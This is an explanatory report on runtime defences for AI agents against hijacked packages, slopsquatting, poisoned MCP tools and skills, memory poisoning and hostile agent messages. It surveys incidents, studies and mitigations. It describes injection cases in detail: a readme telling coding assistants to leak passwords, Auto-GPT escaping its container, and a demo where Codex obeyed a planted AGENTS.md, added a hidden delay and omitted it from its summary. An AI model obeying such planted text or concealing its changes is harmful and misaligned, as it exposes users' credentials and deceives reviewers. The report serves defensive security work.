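# Runtime defences for AI agents against compromised components, unsafe code, poisoned memory and hostile messages

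## Which risks of AI agents cannot be settled at design time?

An AI agent is a large language model that software runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. Agents write and test programs, search the web, answer email and operate business systems. Their designers choose the model, write its instructions and decide which systems it can access. But much of what shapes an agent's behaviour appears only while it works, including software it downloads, code it has just written, notes from an earlier session and messages from other agents. Runtime defences are the barriers and checks that operate while the agent works. They borrow heavily from ordinary computer security, but agents add a complication because, unlike most software, they can treat a sentence in a document as an order.

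### One task from start to finish

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to add PDF invoices to a company's billing service and deploy the result to a test server.

The language model itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, builds its prompts, runs its tool calls and stores its memory. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* similarly distinguishes the model, the loop and the harness. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation of a commercial coding agent, describes a loop of three phases that blend into one another: gather context, take action, verify results. At each turn the model's output can include a call to a tool, which is a function that the harness runs. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, divides tools into retrieval tools, which collect information, and execution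 tools, which change something. Our agent first uses retrieval tools to read the billing code and finds no library for making PDFs.

So the agent installs a package of ready-made code from a public registry, to which almost anyone can upload. A component is anything an agent loads from outside, such as a package or a tool server. The company's ticket system, for example, offers its functions to the agent through a tool server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting agents to such servers. The harness requests the server's list of tools, which includes a name, a plain-language description and an input format for each. It puts these into the model's prompt, and the model chooses which to use. The MCP documentation describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can discover and invoke them automatically. MCP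 is widely used. Model Context Protocol (2026) puts downloads of its main development kits at close to half a billion a month.

The agent also loads a skill that a colleague wrote about the company's invoice layout. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) defines skills as folders of instructions, scripts and resources that an agent loads when a task needs them. The Agent Skills standard requires only one file of metadata and instructions, but also allows executable scripts.

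Now the agent writes the export code and some tests and runs them, preferably in a sandbox, which limits the files, network addresses and system functions a program can reach. A test fails because the billing service stores amounts in cents. The agent fixes the code and records the convention in its long-term memory, which it can read in later sessions. It looks up the release procedure in the engineering handbook, which is in a retrieval store (a collection of documents that the harness searches at run time, adding the best matches to the prompt). Then it sends a message asking a second agent, which holds the credentials for the test server, to deploy the new version.

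Suppose the PDF package comes with a readme file containing an instruction for coding assistants to include the project's passwords in any deployment request. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material the model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. It works because the harness joins the designer's instructions, the developer's request and the fetched text into one sequence, and nothing in that sequence reliably establishes which parts carry authority. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this "Prompt–Data Isomorphism" in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents at run time. In direct prompt injection, the attacker controls part of the agent's own input. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the text in a web page, file or tool description that the agent later fetches. One common response is to put markers around fetched text and train models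 to rank the designer's instructions above it. Yang and colleagues argue that text which works through its meaning can get round such markers. They base this on how models use context, not on measurements, so their argument is a reason to add further defences but doesn't show how often the markers fail.

### What a designer can and cannot fix in advance

The design-time specification is everything people set before deployment: the agent's goals, prompts, roles, permitted tools and written policies. A runtime control is a barrier or check that operates while the agent runs. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* similarly separates development, when developers define intent, permissions and constraints, from operation, when someone has to monitor and control behaviour continuously.

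Many risks can be settled at design time. Microsoft gives the example of an attacker who tries to persuade a support agent to add an action that forwards logs to an outside address. An agent on Microsoft's Copilot Studio platform cannot do this, because any change to its logic requires republishing. Kim and colleagues make a more general point. They describe agents along seven dimensions (trust in inputs, access to sensitive data, workflow, actions, memory, tools and user interface) and find that more flexibility along them generally gives attackers more ways in. A chatbot with no tools, no memory and no outside data avoids nearly every problem discussed here, but it also cannot do tasks such as processing PDF invoices. Design therefore cannot settle four risks as long as the agent keeps the abilities that make it useful.

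Approval of a component covers only the version that was reviewed. Yang and colleagues point out that in a conventional program, a line such as `import numpy` resolves to a specific binary hash (a fingerprint of the file's contents) before deployment. The coding agent, by contrast, chose its PDF library while it was running. MCP builds change into the protocol. Under the specification of Model Context Protocol (2025), a server can declare that it will notify clients when its list of tools changes, and since July 2026 each list also carries a hint about how long a client may keep its copy. These features are sensible because servers do acquire new tools, but they also mean that the tool description the model reads may differ from the one a reviewer read months earlier. A designer can freeze versions, but a frozen list of packages would have stopped the PDF task at its first step, and the operator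 of a remote tool server can still replace the code behind an unchanged description.

Generated code does not exist at design time, so the designer cannot inspect it. The designer can forbid the agent to run new programs, but then it can no longer work as a coding agent. Allowing it to run them leaves open what any particular program will do, and the program depends on what the agent has just read. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) retells an old case involving Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent. While browsing a page under an attacker's control, it followed instructions to download and run a script, which its designers could not have found by reviewing their own software. The commands ran inside a container (a common, fairly light form of sandbox) and then exploited configuration mistakes to break out onto the host machine.

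An agent's memory is usually empty or nearly empty when the designer approves the system. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code says that two kinds of text carry over between sessions: instruction files written by people, and notes the agent writes itself from corrections and preferences. The harness loads both at the start of every conversation. The note about cents is of the second kind and is harmless. But if the agent had instead followed the readme and noted that this project takes its packages from an unfamiliar registry, every later session would begin with that note. Sotiropoulos observes that companies increasingly use memory to adapt an agent without retraining its model, which moves the risks of fine-tuning (further training on new examples) from controlled training pipelines into deployed systems. A firm that would never retrain its model on unreviewed web text may be doing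 something similar through memory every day. Retrieval stores pose the same problem, because the handbook changes whenever an employee edits it.

Finally, the content of messages between agents is determined only during use. The deployment agent's designer can settle who may write to it and in what format, but the content of a request depends on everything the coding agent has read, including the readme. If the readme's line has ended up in the request, the deployment agent receives it from a trusted sender. The sender may also be an impostor. Sotiropoulos describes an attack on A2A (Agent2Agent, an open protocol for communication between agents) in which the attacker registers a fake agent with a copied description, and the other agents accept it and send it their coordination messages. Checking identities would stop the impostor but would not prevent a genuine agent from passing on poisoned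 text.

Runtime controls enforce rules that somebody wrote beforehand, so a sceptic could argue, half rightly, that the real decision is made at design time. But applying a rule can depend on facts that are only available while the agent is running. The rule "deploy only code that has passed its tests" is complete before the agent starts, yet something still has to check, just before deployment, whether the particular build has passed.

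Claude Code makes the difference quite concrete. A team can write the rule into the project's instruction file, but Anthropic's documentation describes the contents of such files as "context, not enforced configuration". To block an action whatever the model decides, it directs developers to a hook, a piece of code that the harness runs before a tool call. So the same rule can live in two places. In the instruction file it is one more piece of text in the prompt, alongside the text of the readme. In the hook it is a condition that the call has to meet. (A check of this sort, between the model and its tools, is an action gate.)

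The other half of the sceptic's argument holds, because a control is only as good as the rule it enforces. Microsoft warns that an agent can be "working as designed" and still take steps that a human would be unlikely to approve, because its permissions were too broad or its boundaries unclear. A control that enforced those permissions would allow every such step.

### The assumed attacker

How well a defence works depends on the attacker it is meant to stop. From here on, this report assumes the attacker that Yang and colleagues call the "Man-in-the-Environment". This attacker controls material the agent will encounter, such as a package, web page, tool server or shared document, but not the model's weights, its system prompt (the designer's standing instructions) or the machines that host it. The name is adapted from the "man-in-the-middle" of classical security, who tampers with the channel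 between two honest parties. Here the channel may be secure, but the material at the far end is malicious and has no effect until the agent fetches it on its own initiative.

Kim and colleagues sort attackers by access into external ones, user-level ones who can write into the agent's input, and internal ones who can reach its parts. The man in the environment corresponds to their external attacker, which they consider the most constrained of the three and highly realistic. The two surveys differ on memory poisoning. Kim and colleagues assign it to the internal attacker, who writes to the memory store directly, while Yang and colleagues stress that an agent can poison itself by saving what an attacker has fed it. The running example supports the second view, at least for agents that take their own notes, because whoever wrote the readme never touches the memory store and the agent itself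 does the writing.

The assumption excludes hostile employees with access to the host and models with backdoors trained into them. Messages between agents fit it slightly less well, because someone can alter or replay them in transit. This is a conventional man-in-the-middle attack, and a defence for messages also has to handle it.

### Static and dynamic supply chains

A software supply chain is everything a program depends on and the people who provide it. Yang and colleagues compare the conventional, static kind with the dynamic kind that an agent assembles while it runs. The last column below applies their comparison to the invoice task.

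| | Conventional software | Agent | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| When dependencies resolve | At build or deployment | While the agent runs | The agent picks a PDF library mid-task |
| What counts as a dependency | Libraries and binaries | Data, outside services and tools | The readme and the handbook, as well as the package |
| Shape | No cycles | Feedback loops | Today's note about cents is input to tomorrow's session |
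| What attacks exploit | Flaws in code | The meaning of text | A sentence in a readme |
| Who stands upstream | A verified vendor | Whatever source turns up at run time | Whoever uploaded the package |

The second column makes conventional software look safer than it is. Public registries carried malicious packages well before coding agents existed, and web browsers routinely run unfamiliar code. Most of what is new is in the rows on data and on feedback loops, and Yang and colleagues build their taxonomy of attacks around these.

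Yang and colleagues separate data manipulation that ends with the session, such as a line injected into a web page, from manipulation that persists through long-term memory or a retrieval store. They divide tool use into three phases. In discovery, the agent turns an intention ("make a PDF") into the name of a particular tool or package, and an attacker can exploit this step by offering a plausible name or an appealing description. In implementation, the harness loads the code behind that name, and the attack may be in that code or in another package it pulls in. In invocation, the agent uses the tool with particular arguments and credentials. Even a genuine tool can cause harm in this phase if it has too much authority or if an attacker has steered its arguments. Yang and colleagues therefore hold that proof of a component's origin is useful but not enough, because a manipulated agent can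 do damage with a cryptographically verified tool.

Their most alarming case of the feedback loop is the "Viral Agent Loop". One agent reads a malicious text and, using its ordinary permissions, writes something that contains it, such as an email or wiki page. A second agent retrieves that email or page and does the same. The text spreads even though no program involved has a flaw that a patch could fix. Their main evidence is Morris II, a research demonstration in which an email assistant leaked data and forwarded the malicious text to others. The demonstration shows that the mechanism works, but not that such worms are common.

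### The four risks in the OWASP list

Security teams mostly know these risks by the labels of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit community whose top ten lists are a common baseline in the industry. OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, with more than 100 contributors. The list classifies components that change after approval as agentic supply chain vulnerabilities (ASI04), and code that the agent writes or fetches and then runs as unexpected code execution (ASI05). It also covers memory and context poisoning (ASI06), which includes retrieval stores, and insecure inter-agent communication (ASI07). The other entries are goal hijack (ASI01), tool misuse (ASI02), identity and privilege abuse (ASI03), cascading failures (ASI08), exploitation of human trust (ASI09) and rogue agents (ASI10).

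The entries in the list overlap. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, which announced the list, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario give an exploit of a GitHub tool server as their example of ASI04. In a similar GitHub example in Sotiropoulos's slides, crafted input causes the tool to return output that suggests follow-up actions, and the agent performs them with its own credentials. That example could equally be classified as goal hijack or tool misuse. Prompt injection plays a part in most of the entries, so the number of incidents counted under each would depend a good deal on who classified them.

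The evidence for the four entries was also uneven at the time of publication. Sotiropoulos and colleagues name a case for each of ASI04, ASI05 (Auto-GPT again) and ASI06 (an attack on the long-term memory of Google's Gemini assistant). For ASI07, they refer to spoofed messages that misdirected whole clusters of agents but name no case.

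## How do compromised packages, tools and skills reach agents?

Attackers can reach an agent through its components in at least five ways. They can hijack a package that people already trust, register a package name that a language model has made up, run a hostile tool server, publish a malicious skill, or use one bad dependency to rewrite the files that instruct the agent. Nesbitt's *package security problems for ai agents* (2026) points out that tool servers and skills are distributed through the same registries as ordinary packages and share their problems, such as stolen maintainer accounts.

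Most of the counts below come from companies that sell security products, including OX Security and Glow Security, the firm behind Glow Labs. Some of their percentages are shares of the components they had already flagged as suspicious, not of all components.

### Hijacked packages

A package can include a script that runs as soon as someone installs it. If an attacker steals a maintainer's publishing credentials and adds a malicious script to a new version, everyone who installs the latest version runs the attacker's code. The agent in the invoice example might pick the best-known PDF library for good reasons and still install malware.

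According to Cline's security advisory, someone used a stolen publishing token in February 2026 to release a compromised version of Cline, a coding agent that developers install from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. An extra install script in that version put a second agent, OpenClaw, on the user's machine. OpenClaw is legitimate software, so the damage was much smaller than it could have been. Shortly before the release, the security researcher Adnan Khan had described how an attacker could get Cline's publishing credentials. Cline used an AI agent to sort incoming GitHub issues, and a hostile issue title could take over that agent.

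Worms automate the theft, because malware on one developer's machine can use the credentials it finds there to infect more packages. SC Media, in a roundup produced with OWASP, describes two waves in May and June 2026, Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma. The first compromised more than 170 packages with over 518 million combined downloads, a figure that measures the packages' popularity, not how many machines ran the malware. OpenAI confirmed that the malware compromised two employees' devices and that the attackers took limited credential material. The second wave put backdoors into 32 Red Hat packages and led GitHub to disable 73 Microsoft repositories.

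These figures don't measure the chance that a particular installation fetches a hijacked version, which depends on how popular the package is and how quickly the registry removes the bad release.

### Names that models invent or remember

Language models sometimes write code that installs a package that doesn't exist. Normally the installation fails, but an attacker can ask the same models for code, collect the nonexistent names and register malicious packages under them. The next developer or agent to get the same suggestion then installs the malware, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a trusted name. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with the usual term for this, "slopsquatting".

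Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, carried out the first systematic study of how often models name packages that do not exist. They gave 16 models programming tasks in Python and JavaScript, half taken from Stack Overflow questions and half generated from descriptions of popular packages, and collected 576,000 code samples. They extracted package names from install commands and also asked each model which packages its code and the task required. They then checked the names against the January 2024 listings of npm and PyPI, the main Python registry. Of 2.23 million package mentions, 440,445 (19.7%) referred to packages that did not exist, under 205,474 different names. The average rate was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, and 21.7% for open ones.

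An invented package name is only useful to an attacker if it comes up again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced invented names and ran each one another ten times. Of those names, 43% came back in all ten runs and 39% in none. An attacker can find the names that recur by repeating the same prompts.

These models are now old. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2). They invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned. The GPT models had roughly the same rate in 2024, so most of the progress since then has been in open models, or at least in DeepSeek, the only open model in the sample. Small open models still do much worse. The eight models in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses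 Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), some of them very small, invented 24.7% of Python package names without defences.

The comparison over time is a bit rough because Churilov took package names from install commands and import statements rather than asking the models for lists. It is also easy to overcount. Earlier versions of the paper reported rates about a quarter higher, largely because they wrongly counted correct import statements whose module name differs from the package name.

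All five models invented the same 104 names, so registering just one of them could reach the users of four AI companies. When Churilov checked the live registries in November 2026, 25 of the 2,282 invented names, about 1%, had been registered within roughly six months. One of the 25 carried malware. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of most of the others, and defenders also reserve names, so the number of attacks could be anywhere from one to about twenty. The list of shared names had been public by accident for most of that time, but the published names were no more likely to be registered than comparable unpublished ones, though the test was small and could only have detected a large effect. Perhaps more worrying, the models also suggested at least 23 names whose packages the registries had already removed as malware.

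The models in these experiments wrote code without access to tools. An agent can search the registry before it installs a package, which should catch a name that doesn't exist but not one that an attacker has already registered. The attacker can also be an agent. SC Media reports that an Anthropic test agent published a malicious package after reading setup instructions that named a nonexistent dependency.

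Models also suggest real packages that are out of date. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* describes a Glow Labs study of real coding sessions in which an agent installed or suggested a deprecated MCP server. In one example, a developer asked for a GitHub server, and the agent chose an Anthropic reference server that its maintainers had archived in May 2025 instead of the one GitHub maintains. In 98% of the sessions, the agent appears to have taken the name from the model's training data, and in the rest the user asked for the old package. Glow Labs looked only at sessions with a deprecated server, so the 98% doesn't measure how often agents choose one.

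These servers contain flaws that the maintainers will not fix, though nobody planted anything malicious in them. Glow Labs found four serious flaws. The worst is in a server that lets an agent control a web browser, where a prompt injection can start any program on the machine in place of the browser. Help Net Security reports that the deprecated packages have been downloaded 17.3 million times since July 2025 and that Glow Labs has seen no exploitation so far. Looking a package up before installing it doesn't reliably help. In one session, the agent checked npm, saw the deprecation notice, installed the package anyway and never told the user.

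### Hostile and changing tool servers

A tool server can do harm with text alone, because the harness copies each tool's description into the model's prompt. An attacker who writes an instruction into that description ("tool poisoning") can influence the agent even if the agent never calls the tool. A tool's results can also carry instructions, and they can deceive the human as well. Island's *your ai can be given secret instructions in plain english* reports that 0.8% of the MCP servers this vendor scanned return output with deceptive terminal codes, which can hide text or clear the screen. The developer's terminal may then display something different from what the agent reports.

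OX Security analysed 542,207 open-source components across npm, PyPI, MCP servers and skills between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 22% of the MCP servers OX flagged contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, while 16% ran code when installed or imported. Hostile text was therefore somewhat more common among the flagged servers than the behaviour traditional malware scanners look for. These percentages cover only flagged servers, so they don't show what share of all servers is hostile.

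Getting a malicious server listed on a marketplace seems easy. getcommit.dev's *MCP's Security Crisis Is Architectural, Not Accidental* reports that OX submitted a proof-of-concept malicious server to 11 marketplaces and 9 accepted it.

A server can also change after someone has approved it. Many configuration files name a server's package without a version number, so the harness fetches the newest version each time the agent starts. Aguara Watch, which monitors more than 42,000 tools, found 502 servers set up like this. A remote server can change without any change on the user's machine. OX's research lead writes in The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) that the code behind a remote server can differ entirely from its public repository, so reviewing the repository proves little. OX's study of 542,207 components found that 67% of MCP servers ran on infrastructure their publishers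 controlled, where outsiders cannot verify the code.

An attacker can take over a server's address if its domain registration expires. For the article in The Hacker News, OX examined 15,465 listed servers, which shared 5,095 hostnames. About 2.3% of the hostnames no longer worked, and six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. The new owner would receive requests from every agent still configured to use the old server. Only six hostnames were exposed in this way, but the attack requires no technical skill.

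Still, changes after approval may be the smaller part of the problem. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 82% of the malicious servers were already malicious in the first version OX observed. Some of these may have had harmless earlier versions, since OX watched for only a few months. But a defence that only compares each version with the previous one would have missed most of the malicious servers OX found.

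### Is command execution in MCP a flaw?

OX Security and Anthropic disagree about how MCP starts local servers. The harness runs a command from its configuration to launch the server as a separate program on the same machine. The two communicate through the server's standard input and output, so this mechanism is called the STDIO transport. The command can be anything the operating system accepts.

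OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls this a vulnerability by design. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, OX's researchers came to this view while testing GPT Researcher, an open-source research tool that let users enter the command to start their own MCP server. Any command they entered ran on the host, even if no MCP server started and the user got an error message. The researchers traced the behaviour through LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, to Anthropic's official MCP code. They say they ran commands on six live services of companies with paying customers, and that their reports led to ten entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. OX estimates that 200,000 servers are at risk.

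Anthropic replied that this is not a valid vulnerability, because changing the configuration requires the user's explicit permission. Anthropic and LangChain both called the behaviour "expected". Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with STDIO, but left developers to secure their own code. According to ITPro, OX responded that tens of thousands of developers who are not security engineers cannot each be expected to find and fix a problem in a kit they trust. Anthropic declined all four changes OX requested, which getcommit.dev lists as running only what a manifest declares, blocking high-risk programs, requiring developers to opt in before using dynamic arguments, and having marketplaces verify signed manifests.

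The disagreement depends on whether the person who edits the MCP configuration owns the machine that runs the commands. A developer who edits it on a personal laptop can already run commands there, so MCP gives them no new access. On a hosted service, a stranger can fill in a form and have a command run on the company's server, which the stranger has no authority to permit. The operator of such a service has made a mistake, but OX found the same mistake in enough products that a stricter default seems worthwhile. A list of permitted programs would not eliminate the problem, however. Many servers start through npx, npm's command for downloading and running a package, and a list that allows npx also allows it to fetch a malicious package.

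### Malicious skills

A malicious skill can consist entirely of ordinary sentences, which the agent follows with permissions it already has. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 26% of the skills OX flagged contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, 44% contained instructions to send data out, and none ran code on installation. Noma Security, another vendor, argues in Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) that skills are harder to monitor than tools. Defenders can log a tool call's inputs and outputs and match them to known actions, but the effect of a skill's text depends on the rest of the conversation.

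Two audits each found that about one skill in fifty was malicious. Snyk scanned 3,984 skills in February 2026 and confirmed 76 as malicious (1.9%), according to Obot AI's *The New Supply Chain Frontier*. Straiker examined 3,505 skills on ClawHub, a large marketplace, and found 71 that were overtly malicious (2.0%) and another 73 with high-risk behaviour, according to Briefly's *Autonomous AI Agents Provide New Class of Supply Chain Attack*. Counts vary widely with the definition, and the same Snyk audit gives a "flaw rate" of 36%. These rates also don't show how many agents installed the malicious skills.

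Attackers have found ways to raise that number. Straiker describes a campaign that promoted malicious ClawHub skills on Moltbook, a social network for agents, and emptied cryptocurrency wallets. An agent recommended the skills, so developers did not have to search for them.

TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports on Zenity Labs' research into another campaign, on skills.sh, a public registry run by the cloud company Vercel. The attackers copied existing skills and published them under similar names. The copies were harmless until they had collected enough installs, when the attackers added instructions to gather passwords, access keys and cloud credentials and send them away. One family of these skills reached 1.7 million installs, but one user may account for several, and Zenity couldn't say how many people lost data. Vercel and Microsoft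 removed the skills Zenity identified, but anyone who had already installed one still had to delete it by hand.

### Instruction files altered by a dependency

Coding agents trust a project's instruction file, often named AGENTS.md, because the team is supposed to have written it. But a dependency that runs during a build can often write to the same folder.

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* demonstrates an attack on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, through a malicious library. NVIDIA's security testers wrote the library and a small greeting program that used it. They switched off the agent's internet access and asked it to change the greeting. When the library ran, it detected the Codex environment and wrote its own AGENTS.md instruction file. Codex followed that file, added a five-minute delay to the program and left the delay out of its summary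 of the change. It also inserted a comment asking any AI that summarised the code not to mention the delay. NVIDIA presents this as a single demonstration and gives no success rate.

OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack adds no significant risk beyond that of a compromised dependency. NVIDIA concedes that the attacker could already run code, but sees the ability to redirect the agent as a new kind of risk.

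OpenAI is right about this particular harm. The greeting program called the malicious library every time it ran, so the library could have caused the delay by itself. It could probably have edited the source file directly too. But the agent gives the attacker more than the library does. It writes the explanation that human reviewers read, and in other settings it may hold credentials or have access to systems that the build process doesn't. Its edits also remain in the code after someone removes the library.

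Criminals seem to find the technique useful. The worms of May and June 2026 already had code running on developers' machines, yet SC Media reports that they also exploited the configuration files of Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor, which gave them a chance to run again later. Nobody has published a count of the projects with instruction files altered in this way.

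## How can an agent's components be verified before and during use?

A check on a component can establish where it came from, whether it has changed since someone approved it, or whether it does anything harmful. Most controls deal with origin and change. Only scanners look for harm, and they make many mistakes.

An agent's components need to be verified even if its permissions and logs are good. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, point out that a system can correctly identify an agent, authorise its actions and record every one of them while one of the agent's dependencies is malware added the day before. Their employer, the vendor Aurite AI, has not yet connected its own supply-chain checks to its running system.

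### Pins, signatures and build records

A project that pins its dependencies records the exact version of each package in a lockfile, usually with a hash of its contents. The installer hashes each package it downloads and stops if the result differs from the recorded hash. A match shows that the agent gets the same bytes as the person who wrote the lockfile. A developer who had pinned an earlier version of Cline would not have received the hijacked release.

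Pinning doesn't show that the recorded version was safe, and it keeps old flaws in place until someone updates the lockfile. It also can't help with a package that the agent picks mid-task, like the PDF library. Pinning also has to cover every dependency. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration by the security firm SafeDep in which a skill's script named a package without a version. Each run automatically installed the newest version, so an attacker could publish a malicious one after the skill had been reviewed.

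A signature lets the harness accept updates without a new pin each time. The publisher signs each release with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) describes this scheme for MCP servers. The machine running the agent stores the publisher's public key, signed metadata names the current release, and the machine verifies every later release against the key. A valid signature proves that whoever holds the private key released these exact bytes, but not what the bytes do, because it covers any hidden routine or compromised dependency along with the rest of the code. One local server process usually handles every call in a session, so a hidden routine could collect the inputs to every call.

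A build attestation adds a signed record of how someone made the package. Three projects supply the parts:

- in-toto defines a format for signed statements about the steps in producing software.
- SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies what a statement about a build should contain and grades how hard it is to forge.
- Sigstore issues signing certificates that last only minutes, tied to an identity such as a particular GitHub workflow, and logs the signatures publicly.

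The build service compiles the package from a particular version of the source code, hashes the result and signs a statement, called an attestation, that links the hash to that version. The installer then checks the hash, the signature and whether the source repository is the expected one. A stolen publishing token, like the one in the Cline attack, isn't enough to produce an attestation, so an installer that required one would reject the release. But if an attacker gets malicious code into the repository itself, the build service will produce a valid attestation for the malicious package.

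A bill of materials lists the components in a piece of software, with their versions and often their hashes. When someone identifies a malicious package, a company can use the list to find which of its systems contain it, but the list doesn't show that any component is safe. Li and colleagues note that after the skills.sh campaign, copies of the malicious skills survived in other repositories and on users' machines, and the skills framework has no way to recall them. A bill of materials that listed skills would at least show which systems to check. A list made at deployment is out of date as soon as the agent installs something, so the harness has to add each component as it loads.

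### Delayed releases and disabled install scripts

A company can make its agents install everything through a private registry, which copies packages from the public one and holds back each new release for some days so that others have time to discover any malware. The delay also blocks an invented package name that an attacker registered yesterday. But a release that has passed the delay is only known to have had no problems reported so far. The delay does little against an attack that stays unnoticed for longer, and the skills.sh campaign ran for a month. It also holds back urgent security fixes, so someone has to be able to make exceptions.

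Disabling install scripts removes one way for a malicious package to run code. It would have prevented the Cline release from installing OpenClaw. Some legitimate packages need these scripts to compile parts of their code, so developers usually keep a short list of exceptions. Malicious code in the rest of a package still runs when a program imports it. Disabling install scripts also doesn't protect against most malicious skills, because they don't run code on installation.

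### A worked example: the digest of an approved tool

*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, notes that the protocol gives clients no built-in way to check that a tool is still the one the user approved. It advises them to store hashes of approved definitions. *MCPGuard* (2025) describes a malicious project, disclosed by the security company Invariant Labs, that exploited the lack of such a check. Its `get_fact_of_the_day` tool had changed so that it sent the user's WhatsApp history to an attacker's phone number while still appearing to offer trivia.

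Suppose a user approves a trivia tool like this while it is harmless, and its server runs on the user's own machine. The harness takes the tool's name, its description, its input schema (the arguments it accepts) and its code. It puts them in a fixed order, marks where each one ends, and computes a digest:

D = SHA-256(name, description, input schema, code)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function that turns an input of any length into a 256-bit digest. Changing one character of the input gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second input with the same one. The harness stores D alongside the server's identity.

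At the start of the next session, the harness fetches the tool's definition, reads the code from disk and computes the digest again. If it matches D, the tool loads. If it doesn't, the harness withholds the tool, shows the user what changed and asks for a new approval. The harness has to check the digest before the tool's description enters the prompt, because a poisoned description there could influence the model.

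| Change after approval | Does the digest change? |
|---|---|
| The description gains a sentence asking for the user's chat history | Yes |
| The input schema gains a field for "conversation context" | Yes |
| Someone edits the code on the user's machine | Yes |
| A library that the code uses gets a new version | Only if the digest also covers installed libraries |
| The code starts fetching different content from the same web address | No |
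| The publisher replaces the code on its own remote server | No |
| The tool returns a hostile instruction in its result | No |

A check once per session also misses changes during the session, so the harness should recompute the digests whenever it fetches a new tool list.

If the trivia tool ran on the publisher's server, the harness could not read its code. It could hash only the name, description and schema that the server sends. The publisher could also send a digest of the code, but a dishonest publisher would keep sending the old digest while running new code.

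*ETDI* (2025) proposes signed and versioned tool definitions, which are a partial solution. A definition can include a hash of the server's API contract, which formally describes the requests the server accepts and the replies it gives. If the contract changes, the hash changes and the user has to approve the tool again. But a server can start copying every request to an attacker without changing its contract. Some processors can sign a measurement of the program they have loaded, which the harness could check, but the publisher has to use such hardware and someone has to review the program behind the measurement. Most of the MCP servers OX studied run on their publishers' infrastructure, so the digest usually can't include the code that runs.

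### Gaps in the Agent Skills specification

A harness could use the same kind of digest for skills, but the Agent Skills specification doesn't require one. Li and colleagues show that approval attaches to a skill's identity, not to a version of its contents, so a single approval at installation covers every later session, even after someone changes the files. They suggest tying approval to a hash of the contents. Since that would interrupt users at every update, they also suggest asking again only when a change affects the skill's behaviour beyond some threshold. I doubt such a threshold would be easy to set, because it would require working out how a change of wording affects what an agent does, which scanners already struggle to do.

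The specification also doesn't say what a harness must do with `allowed-tools`, a field where the author can list the tools a skill may use. Claude Code checks the list when authorising tool use, but Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents, doesn't read it. A company might therefore review a skill in a program that uses the list and then deploy it in one that doesn't. Authors also don't have to declare what a skill needs, and without that declaration nobody can tell whether a sandbox is tight enough for it.

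Nothing checks that a skill's instructions match its description. The harness puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt at startup, so hostile text in either reaches the model even if the agent never uses the skill. A reviewer who skims the description and concentrates on the instructions could miss it. When a skill runs scripts, the model normally sees only their output, not their code. In December 2025, the security company Cato Networks demonstrated a skill disguised as a GIF converter that ran ransomware while returning ordinary output to the agent.

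The most troublesome gap in verification is material outside the skill's folder. In June 2026, researchers at Air Security published a skill whose files contained nothing malicious but told the agent to consult a documentation page that the researchers controlled. After the skill passed review, they put the payload on that page and gained control of more than 26,000 agents. Every scanner they tried had cleared the skill, and a hash of its files would not have changed. The same group found that 17,822 of 142,836 published skills refer to untrusted outside instructions.

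Individual vendors can fix some of this by enforcing `allowed-tools` or isolating scripts. Binding every approval to a version would require a change to the standard. ChatGPT's plugins used a stricter design in 2023 and 2024. They could perform only the operations in a reviewed list, and their code ran on the provider's servers. But writing a plugin required programming skill, and few people wrote or used them.

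### How well do scanners work?

The simplest scanners apply fixed rules, such as flagging code that reads a password file and then contacts an outside address. Others add a language model to check whether the instructions and code, taken together, fit the skill's stated purpose. Some use an agent that opens files, collects suspicious findings and reviews them before giving a verdict. Scanners for tool servers can apply the same methods to tool descriptions and to any code they can obtain. The error rates below are for skill scanners.

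Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. The best overall was skill-vetter, a set of instructions for a coding agent, running on the open model Qwen3.6. It caught 93.0% of the malicious skills and wrongly blocked 6.3% of the harmless ones. ClawHub's own rule-based scanner blocked no harmless skills but caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones. The test was somewhat easier than real use, because the researchers left out skills with unclear intent and skills that were risky but not malicious.

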